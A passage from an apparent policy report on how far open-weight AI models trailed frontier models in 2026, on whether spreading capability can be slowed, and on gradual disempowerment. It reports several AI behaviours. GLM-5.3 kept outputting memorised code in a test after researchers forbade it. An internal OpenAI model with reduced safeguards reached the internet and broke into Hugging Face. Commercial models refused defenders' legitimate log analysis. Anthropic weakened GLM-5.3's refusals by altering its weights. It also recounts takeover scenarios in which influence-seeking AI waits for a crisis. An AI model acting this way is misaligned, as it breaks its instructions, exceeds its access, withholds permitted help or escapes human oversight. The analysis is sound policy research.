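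Two government bodies run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also uses item response theory, in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) among other reports. Z.ai is the international name of Zhipu AI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compares release dates of models that perform alike, in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

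| Date | What the test covered | Follower | Backward lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability | Best open-weight models, average | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | CAISI |
| May 2026 | General ability | Best open-weight models, average since January | 4 months (8 points) | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
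| July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
| September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photos | Best open-weight models | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by 3 December | Raschka |

CAISI's estimates of the lag in general ability are about twice as long as Epoch AI's. One possible reason is that CAISI includes a programming test it wrote itself and has not published.

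In cybersecurity, the lag also depends on the length of the task. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on 70 short exercises. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. UK AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests, and cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

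### Public and private tests

A comparison from the first half of 2026 used 17 benchmarks to measure how far open-weight models were behind closed ones. For each of a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart, it measured the time between the first closed model passing that score and the first open-weight model doing so. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions the testers try to keep secret.

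The most likely explanation is that developers of open models tune them to public tests, or fail to remove the questions from their training data. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this. GLM-5.2 scored 75% to GPT-5.5's 81% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public collection of programming problems, but 42% to 78% on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language. However, Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model, beat GPT-5.5 on the public test and trailed it by 17 points on the private one, so the pattern isn't limited to open models.

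Memorised answers may inflate scores even if nobody deliberately tuned the model to raise them. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model repeatedly output memorised code even when researchers forbade it. Irregular had also seen closed models draw on memorised code.

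Tuning probably doesn't account for the whole difference between 4 to 6 months and 8 to 10. The private benchmarks tested different skills from the public ones and included all three reasoning tests in the comparison. OpenAI also had access to some of the questions in one private benchmark, FrontierMath, which could have raised closed models' scores and lengthened the lag. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), however, gives a counterexample to the longer lag on private tests, ranking Kimi K3 second only to Fable 5 on a fully private test of office work. For unfamiliar problems, the private figure of 8 to 10 months still seems the better guide, because a model can't have practised on unpublished questions.

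### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Until then, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Moonshot AI claimed less than that headline, conceding in *Kimi K3* (2026) that the model trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, with a "noticeable gap" in user experience.

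Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Vision and agent tasks made up 24 of the 35, and none tested cyber skills or really hard mathematics.

Outside testers found both strengths and large gaps in K3. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it third on its Intelligence Index, comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It came first, ahead of Fable 5, in a contest where people vote on web pages built by models. But it scored about 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models scored close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

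Kimi K3's cyber results were also well below the frontier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The best models achieved the most severe kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine, on an average of 20 flaws, while K3 achieved it on none. In the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

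The estimate of K3's lag therefore depends on which skills the index emphasizes. scaling01 gets about a month and a half from the Intelligence Index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems. A preliminary ECI score calculated by scaling01 gives a lag of about five months. Raschka gets 95 days from the Progress Index, counting to the release of K3's weights.

The programmer Florian Brand also had a mixed experience with K3. In *Open models recap*, a podcast with Lambert from the following week, he rates its programming at roughly the level of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. It wrote simpler, more readable code, but OpenAI's programming agent then found unusual cases that K3 had missed. K3 was close to the frontier in programming but much further behind in mathematics.

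### Running a frontier-level model at home

Epoch AI found in August 2025 that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year. Its *Open-weight models* list, which runs to the end of October 2026, contains no newer figure.

The ECI scores tentatively suggest that "within a year" still held in early 2026. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash came out in February 2026, ten months after o3, and scored 145 in Epoch AI's data, compared with 147 for o3. It is a hosted version of a model with 35 billion weights, which takes up about 18 gigabytes at four bits per weight and so fits on an expensive gaming card. The comparison is rough because the interval for Qwen's score runs from 141 to 151, and compressing a model to four bits can reduce its accuracy.

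The strongest open models need far more memory than a home computer has. At four bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 44 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. Moonshot AI recommends running it on 64 or more specialised chips, so hobbyists have to wait for a smaller model that they can run at home.

### Why the true gap could be longer or shorter

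Lags counted from a closed model's release leave out the time its developer held it back. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement and 15 weeks before the first release of Fable 5, a public model of similar ability. Counting from February would add three and a half months to any lag measured from Fable 5's first release. scaling01 notes that the February version may not have been the finished one.

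An open release may also take time to become useful. Moonshot's servers were overloaded after K3's launch, and Lambert thought the model's size might add a month before people could adapt it at scale. Brand was more optimistic, because hosting companies now often get the weights in advance.

Poor hosting can make an open model look worse than it is. Testers often send private questions to third-party hosts so that the model's developer won't see them, and a host's software errors can lower the score unnoticed. Artificial Analysis began to measure this loss of accuracy in August 2026. CAISI avoided the problem with GLM-5.2 by running the weights on its own rented servers, after reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. Bad hosting is therefore unlikely to explain GLM-5.2's six-month lag or its poor PortBench result. UK AISI says it probably underestimated open models slightly, because it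 made no special effort to maximize their performance.

Government cyber tests may also overstate the gap that matters to an attacker. CAISI tests American closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, but the public versions block many such requests. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Open models can also be much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a long run on UK AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the weaker model for the price of one with the stronger.

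### Is the gap closing?

Measured in months on broad public tests, the gap between leaders and followers has been fairly steady. Raschka finds that, at release, Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Raschka measures each lag from the first closed model with the same score, so these lags show whether followers are gaining on the current frontier.

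The gap in cyber capabilities seems to have narrowed and then stopped narrowing. UK AISI found that open models were 6 to 10 months behind the leaders from January to September 2025, and 4 to 7 months behind in mid-2026. Epoch AI's figure for October is 6 to 7 months, but it used different tests, so this isn't evidence that the gap has widened again. On one benchmark, GLM-5.3 came much closer to Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 came out in August, four months after Mythos Preview was announced.

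The 17-benchmark comparison, which has no later edition, found that the gap on private tests grew between January 2025 and the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a projection that Chinese models could lag by nine months if chip controls become stricter and defences against distillation improve.

A steady lag in months can mean a growing gap in ability if the leaders speed up, and they seem to have done so in late 2026. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the leaders gained about eight ECI points in eight and a half months. Fable 5 scored 160 in June. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, a gain of 14 points in five months. The scores come from different editions of the index, but the change of pace is probably too large to be explained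 by refitting the index. A follower three months behind would have trailed by about three points at the earlier pace and would trail by about eight at the later one.

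## Can the spread be slowed, and who gains if it is?

Leading AI developers are months ahead of their followers, so slowing the spread of AI means extending that lead by months. Governments can limit who buys advanced chips. Developers can guard their models' weights against theft, and can withhold a model or release it in stages. These measures all work to some degree. People mostly disagree about whether the delay hinders attackers or those who would have used the same model to protect themselves.

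### Chip export controls

The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. A developer with fewer chips trains smaller models, runs fewer experiments and serves fewer customers. But by the earlier estimate, widening its compute gap from tenfold to hundredfold would only double its lag.

China is short of chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, the analysts measured the site's cooling equipment in satellite images and worked out how much heat it could remove, and therefore how much electricity the site could use. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate that the site had about 113,000 Huawei chips,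 with the combined computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100s.

Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, as the constraint on Huawei's Horinger data centre, rather than electricity. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow by about three quarters by early 2028. But the record for a single data centre has been doubling every seven months, and if that continues, Horinger will fall from 7% of the record to about 3%.

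But one site may not represent a whole country. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* cites a Bloomberg report that Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt data centre and switched on part of it. If the site used all of that power on chips as efficient as Horinger's, it would have about 40% of Colossus 2's capacity. The report relies on one unnamed source, and the memory shortage is a reason to doubt that most of the site is running.

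Some gaps in the export controls are deliberate. In January 2026 the US government began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to approved Chinese customers case by case, instead of presuming refusal (Commey 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). Three million H200s sold in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the American foreign-policy institute CFR. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that no cap applies to remote use, even of chips more advanced than the H200, and that cloud companies don't publish how much they rent out.

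Chinese chips are also becoming good enough for some AI work. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek announced that Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips were already handling large-scale user traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. It released the software that runs the model on them. Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* points out that this spares smaller Chinese teams much of the work of switching. But by DeepSeek's own figures, reported in Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*, a Huawei chip earns about 37% as much per hour as an unnamed competitor's, so DeepSeek would need 2.7 of them to replace one. The Huawei chips could still be the better buy if they are cheap enough, but DeepSeek didn't disclose what it pays for them. All of this concerns running a finished model, and is not evidence that Huawei's chips are equally good for training one.

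As Commey observes, chip controls can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing the weights of a model it has already trained, and several have published very good ones. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones while the United States kept its advantage in the total number of chips. The controls therefore seem to limit how much AI China can run more than how good its models are. That could matter a great deal if economies come to depend on millions of AI agents, all of which need chips.

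### Security of model weights

A rival that stole a model's weights would get around the chip controls at least once. Developers can reduce the risk of theft by limiting which staff and machines can access the weights. Anthropic's policy, for instance, requires stricter security once a model crosses a set capability threshold.

The value of such security depends on how far ahead the model is. In December 2026, stealing the best closed model on the market would have given someone a lead of about three months over the best free one in general ability, and perhaps six or seven months in cyber skills. Security matters most for models that a developer has not released. It does little against distillation, departing staff or independent reproduction, because none of these involves stealing the model file.

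Developers also have to contain the model itself. In July 2026 an agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. OpenAI's investigation, which Commey summarises, attributed the break-in mainly to an internal research model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards and that had obtained internet access. Nobody had stolen the model, but a capability that OpenAI had kept in-house still did harm outside the company.

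### Withholding and staged release

A developer can also keep a dangerous model to itself, offer it only to vetted customers, or give defenders a copy before everyone else. OpenAI tried a staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, publishing the largest version 264 days after announcing the model. OpenAI and Anthropic now require organisations to register before using their strongest models for cybersecurity, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

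Z.ai, which publishes its models' weights, took a milder step in August 2026, holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. The company had trained the model specifically to find software flaws, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of this skill.

Restricting access to the most capable models worked for a while. After the Hugging Face break-in, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* noted that the hacking ability of Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol was available only through their developers' access programmes, because no open-weight model had it. Within weeks, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 came close on some tasks. Its built-in refusals are no substitute for an access programme, because they can be weakened. Kumari describes how Anthropic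 altered the weights so that the model refused less often but could still do most of its normal work.

Before GLM-5.3, Risky Biz's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued that free models were making the debate about withholding irrelevant, because experts could use them to find flaws even though they were weaker than the withheld models. The article concedes that attackers couldn't tell an open model to run an entire campaign, so withholding still made a difference to people without the expertise.

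Restrictions can also obstruct defenders. To reconstruct the July break-in, Hugging Face's staff needed AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. They first tried commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the records contained real attack commands. The staff then completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines. This is a single case, and Hugging Face didn't name the companies whose models refused.

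### The critical period

In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz define a "critical period" that starts when a capability is first discovered and ends when many less wealthy groups have reproduced it. They want leading developers to use this period to warn governments and to build defences with their stronger models before weaker ones become dangerous.

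For attacks on web browsers, defenders had such a period of roughly six months. It began in late February 2026, when Anthropic's staff got a version of Mythos Preview, and ended around the end of August, when anyone could download GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview on a test of building browser exploits.

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, used the time to fix security flaws. *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview led to fixes for 271 vulnerabilities in a single release, compared with 22 from an earlier search with a weaker Claude model. Mozilla expects defenders to win in the long run. An attacker can spend months looking for one flaw that the defenders missed, but loses that advantage once machines can find all of them cheaply.

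An experiment Epoch AI published in October 2026 shows that early access doesn't stop attackers from learning about a flaw from its fix. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can see a security fix while Mozilla is still testing and distributing the update. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a version of the browser and the public changes made since that version's release. The model identified the security fixes, worked out what they repaired, and built attacks on people who did not have the fixes yet.

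GLM 5.3 broke into all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October, for roughly $1,000 each. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) adds that each attack took 12 to 48 hours to develop and could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a web page. Each relied on an unpublished flaw, which the model found for itself every time. Mozilla closed that flaw on 27 October, after the researchers reported it. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of work.

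The skill had spread from a restricted model to the public. Anthropic had found that Mythos Preview could build working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. So although Mozilla had repaired hundreds of flaws by the autumn, its users were still exposed until each new repair reached them. The slowest step in the defence limits how useful a critical period can be.

Mozilla responded by changing how it publishes fixes. An attacker usually needs one flaw to take over the part of the browser that displays a page, and another to escape from it. Thomas explains in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that Mozilla wants to stagger some fixes so that hints about both flaws are less often visible at the same time. It already keeps some revealing tests secret until the update is out. Such measures help no matter who has the model.

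### Does withholding delay attackers or defenders?

Commey's paper models what happens when a developer restricts an AI system that is useful for both attack and defence. Skilled adversaries look for a substitute by stealing weights, distilling, buying access through intermediaries or waiting for a foreign release. Ordinary defenders, such as hospitals and volunteer programmers, look for one too. Each group has a constant chance of succeeding per unit of time, λ_S for the adversaries and λ_D for the defenders, so the average waits are 1/λ_S and 1/λ_D.

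Restriction therefore gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders whenever adversaries find substitutes faster (λ_S is larger than λ_D). Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. After one year of restriction, 61% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would have a substitute. Publishing the model would have given it to the remaining 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders, so a larger share of defenders would have gained. Nearly all unskilled attackers would also have gained, because they have hardly any other way to get the capability. If defenders find substitutes much faster than adversaries do, publication mainly helps the adversaries.

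A developer might instead give selected defenders a private head start of length τ before publishing. The head start is exclusive only if the defenders have finished deploying their protection, at time T_P, before the adversaries find a substitute and before the public release:

T_P < min(T_S, τ)

If defenders deploy at a rate μ, the probability of this is

μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The last row of the table is Commey's own example. The other rows apply the formula to Commey's baseline adversary, with Z.ai's two weeks as one of the windows.

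| Defenders' average time to deploy | Adversaries' average wait for a substitute | Private window | Chance of an exclusive head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 13 months | 1 year | 70% |
| 5 months | 13 months | 2 weeks | 9% |
| 1 month | 13 months | 2 weeks | 36% |
| 2 years | 3 months | 1 year | 11% |

In the last case, even an unlimited window would give no more than 11%, because the adversaries are much faster. Z.ai's two weeks were probably too short for all but the quickest defenders.

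Commey also compares the overall welfare effects of four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards comes out best in 44% of them, a private window followed by publication in 31%, permanent restriction in 18%, and publication with minimal safeguards in 7%. These shares are weak evidence about the real world because they depend on how wide a range of assumptions Commey allows. The share for permanent restriction, for example, varies from 8% to 32%.

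A more serious limitation is that the model assumes adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently of each other. In 2026 the substitute was often a Chinese open-weight AI model that everyone could download on the same day. Where this is the main source of substitutes, both sides find them at nearly the same rate, and the difference is who has the hardware and staff to use them. Kimi K3, for example, needs too many chips for most small hospitals or small-time criminals to run.

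### How long could a leader pause?

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), an economist argues that a leader six months ahead could pause for more than six months without losing its lead. The six months are how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, which Gan calls a calendar lag. How long the leader can pause depends on the catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need to reach the leader if the leader stopped.

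The two differ because a follower advances partly by its own research and partly by learning from the leader, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. Suppose the follower is 60 points behind on some scale and gains ten points a month, two from its own research and eight from the leader. At that speed it would need six months. But if the leader halts, the follower will be learning only four points a month by the time it has closed half the gap, and almost nothing near the end. With own research a, gap G, and a share δ of the gap learned each month, the catch-up time is

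ln(1 + δG/a) / δ = ln(1 + 8/2) / 0.133 ≈ 12 months

If the follower learned nothing from the leader, the leader could pause for only six months. The 12-month figure isn't a measurement, since Gan takes both the lag and the catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan infers that the follower gets about 80% of its progress from the leader. With a three-month lag and the same share, the leader could pause for about six months.

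In the example, a leader that advances by less than two points a month will eventually fall behind. At three points a month it stays ahead for good, but its lead shrinks towards 7.5 points. By then it could halt for only about three months without losing the lead, so slowing down now means giving up most of its freedom to stop later.

If both countries pause, neither gains on the other, but their stocks of chips keep growing. A secret programme that starts later has more chips and catches up sooner. In Gan's calibration, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. Each side then has less time to notice cheating and respond, and needs more inspections to deter it. In the main example, inspections become too expensive for the agreement to survive after about 19 months. Halving their cost extends this to about 32 months, while doubling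 it prevents any agreement. The 19- and 32-month figures are illustrative because Gan chose the values that the two governments place on winning and surviving, but the response time shrinks whatever those values are.

Export controls and secrecy can therefore also allow more time for a pause. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months. A follower that started with the same six-month lag but had as many chips as the leader and did all its own research would catch up in 4.4 months.

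### Nonproliferation or adaptation?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued for restricting the spread of advanced AI. They compared the technology to the materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They wanted states to track AI chips, secure model weights and require safeguards to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors.

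Their case is strongest where defence can't keep up. Mozilla can send a repair to its users within weeks, but nobody can fix the weaknesses of human bodies that way. Heim and Pilz say that in biotechnology attackers may keep the advantage even if defenders have better models, and they want governments to prepare measures that substantially delay the spread of such capabilities. Terrorists are also easier to delay than states, because they have few other ways to get a comparable model. And published weights can't be recalled, so a government that waits for proof of harm will act too late. But terrorists can download Chinese models as well as American ones, so American restrictions would fail here unless China shared the aim.

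Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), objected that the models to be controlled keep getting cheaper to train. Kembery's *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) cites a projection that the cost of training a model to a given level would fall about a thousandfold in five years. At the fifteenfold annual fall estimated earlier, that would take about two and a half years. A government that now has to watch training runs costing $100 million would then have to watch runs costing $100,000, which a small company or a wealthy hobbyist can afford. Toner proposed using the critical period, which she called an adaptation buffer, to make society more resilient.

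A state that could monitor all those smaller runs would be very powerful, and critics of restriction fear that power as much as they fear that restriction will fail. Kembery warns that over-regulation could entrench some actors' dominance over others. Commey adds that restricting access protects a developer's subscription income and its hold over customers, whether or not it makes anyone safer, so developers may favour more restriction than is good for society. They can also restrict too little, by giving a model away to undercut a competitor while others bear the harm from misuse. Restriction leaves fewer owners of AI, though whether having many owners keeps power divided is a separate question.

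For software flaws, the events of 2026 support Toner's view. The restrictions on Mythos gave Mozilla and others about six months, and most of the benefit came from what they did in that time. But adaptation would have been harder without the delay. The argument for restriction remains much stronger for biological weapons, because there may be no way to adapt fast enough.

Commey lists several unmeasured quantities that would help settle the dispute, including how long skilled attackers need to find a substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, how many attackers depend on a free public release, and how often hosted models refuse legitimate defenders. Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House announced in July 2026 to pass AI-discovered flaws to those who can fix them, could measure the defenders' speed, but the announcement gave no repair times. The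 release of GLM-5.3 offers a natural test of the rest. If break-ins by unskilled attackers rose sharply after August 2026, and investigators traced them to models like it, withholding such models had been protecting people. If most of the rise came from skilled groups that already had substitutes, withholding them had mainly been delaying defenders.

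## Why might decisions pass to AI without anyone planning it?

Every organisation that gets capable AI decides for itself how much to delegate to it. Since 2016, several writers have argued that these decisions could together produce an economy that people no longer control, even though nobody wants that outcome and each decision makes sense to the person making it. They broadly agree that competition would drive the change, but disagree about what would go wrong, and especially about whether people could lose control without AI systems disobeying their owners.

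### From a battery company to an economy without customers

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, its shareholders are saving for retirement, and a mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to football practice. The company then replaces its workers with robots and its chief executive with a program that runs businesses better. Each replacement is profitable. Eventually an automated investment fund owns the company, which makes batteries for lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies. Such an economy could keep building mines, roads and factories without serving anyone.

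Alexander found it easier to explain why one company would do this than why a whole economy would. The simplest economy without customers has two companies, one that makes mining robots from steel and one that uses the robots to produce steel. They could trade with each other indefinitely, but somebody has to pay to set up such a loop, and no customer wants one. The first companies sell to people, the next ones sell to those companies, and every chain of owners should end with a human shareholder. Alexander therefore expected a loop to arise only by accident, perhaps through small errors that add up along a supply chain. If each of a hundred companies served 99% of the purpose of the one before it, the last would serve only 37% of the original purpose. Alexander doubted the scenario as a whole, and thought superintelligent AI would probably transform the world before such an economy could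 grow.

In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) gave a reason why errors might all point the same way. Machine learning relies on trial and error, so it works best for goals that can be measured quickly. A political campaign can try thousands of messages and keep those that win votes for its candidate, but it can't use this method to find out whether voters would be better off if that candidate won. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than all the crimes committed. In his scenario, as AI gets better at pursuing measurable goals, human judgement about everything else has less influence. Companies still maximise profit, but more of it comes from manipulating customers and influencing regulators. People correct the measures for a while, until the system becomes too complex for them to understand. A country that tries to stop the process falls behind economically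 and militarily.

Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, also described a more sudden failure. Training keeps whatever scores well, and an AI system that seeks influence has reason to score well, because people give more responsibility to useful systems. Developers could therefore produce such systems without noticing. They would behave well until a war, a cyberattack or some other crisis left people unable to recover from a widespread failure of automation. Both of Christiano's stories assume that developers fail to make AI intent-aligned, that is, to make it try to do what its developer or owner wants. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said he thought the most likely dangerous future was one in which very few people understand the most important fields.

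### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) describes a fictional disaster that no single person or machine causes. Software companies sell a "management assistant" that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can do nearly all their work, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms close deals fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction, utilities and robotics eventually form what Critch calls a production web, which needs nothing from firms outside it. Within a few years, most of these firms replace all their workers with software and robots, and give them generous redundancy pay.

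People receive a flood of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that the firms are doing harm. But the firms actually pursue whatever objectives their early management software happened to acquire in training, and their boards can no longer tell whether the firms serve people or merely appease them. Eventually the firms use up or ruin things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

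Critch then retells the story with the roles changed. In one version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up with the firms, and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries loosen their rules to attract the firms, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose importance. Every version ends the same way. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that continues no matter who carries out each step. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant, which still gets there if one person wanders off for a moment. If the production web works like this, correcting or shutting down one firm's AI won't stop it, because another firm will take over that firm's role.

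Critch's story depends on a large part of the economy always adopting the most efficient arrangement. One reviewer on the forum where he published it objected that big firms can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may resist.

### Would an obedient firm turn against its owners?

Christiano raised a more basic objection in the discussion under Critch's essay. He argued that a firm with intent-aligned AI would also automate everything, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as it could, but would then pay the profits to its shareholders or spend them as they wished. He asked Critch to name a decision in which such a firm acts against its shareholders. He also asked why, if food or oxygen ran short, the automated chief executive wouldn't work as hard to secure them as it works to build factories, and why it wouldn't tell the board what was happening.

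Critch replied that by then the board has told the chief executive to stop asking. At first the two meet regularly, and the board corrects decisions it dislikes. The meetings slow the firm down, so the board holds fewer of them, even though the chief executive warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would like all the others to slow down too, but they fail to agree, partly because of competition law. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and each board gives up a little of it to keep pace.

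Christiano did not consider such a chief executive aligned. He thought a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent was an AI that keeps its owner content while moving further and further from what the owner really wants.

Christiano also argued that owners who spend money looking after people would lose little ground to competitors. Suppose the average owner reinvests 99% of income, while a more generous one reinvests 95% and spends the rest on people. Christiano estimated that the generous owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. But if the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the saving rate, the share falls by only about a third (10,000^(−0.04) ≈ 0.69), which strengthens Christiano's argument.

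Christiano seems to be right on the narrow question. Suppose a bank's board stops reviewing loans for five years to keep up with its rivals. If the AI running the bank is intent-aligned, the board can still ask it what it has been doing, get an honest answer and give new instructions. The board has given up supervision but still owns and commands the bank. Critch's story also requires something like small misalignments that nobody corrects, or AI systems that obey their own boards but can't reach agreements with each other. Christiano conceded that aligned AI systems won't necessarily bargain successfully.

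Critch put the chance of a race to the bottom that ends in human extinction this century at 10% or more. By 2024, Critch put the chance of extinction after people gradually cede control to AI at 50%. Both figures are one researcher's judgement, and readers can't calculate them from the production web story.

### The six claims of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Shareholders are a minority of the people whom an automated economy would affect. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, the paper that gave the hypothesis its name, consider everyone else as well, and include states and culture alongside the economy. They don't assume any sudden jump in AI's abilities. Their argument consists of six claims:

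1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems on their side through explicit control and implicit control.
3. If the systems come to need less human labour and thought, both kinds of control weaken, and what the systems produce may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
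5. The systems influence one another, so a failure in one can worsen the others.
6. If they fail together, people would probably lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and might even be unable to keep themselves alive.

Explicit control is the influence people exert on purpose, by voting, boycotting, commanding or striking. Implicit control is the influence they have because institutions can't work without their labour and cooperation. For instance, a person can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and can pay for it because some employer needs that person's work. The economy provides coffee without anyone planning it because it depends on people who want things. The two kinds of control overlap in a strike, which workers start deliberately but which succeeds only if their employer needs them.

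Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to displace people for several reasons besides its better decisions. A firm can copy an AI system as soon as it has the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and follow labour law when they hire people, but face few similar costs when they use AI. And once firms expect to automate a job, neither they nor workers have much reason to invest in training for it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that this could weaken supervision of AI, because people learn to judge difficult work by first doing routine work. A firm that automates its junior jobs will later lack experts who can check the AI.

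The first two claims are fairly well supported. Wages have made up about 60% of the American economy's output for over a century, and consumer spending now makes up about 70%, so people are both the economy's main suppliers and its main customers.

The claim that control would weaken depends first on whether AI can replace people completely. In a framework by Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, human work H and AI combine into the total mental work S that an economy can use:

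S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω)

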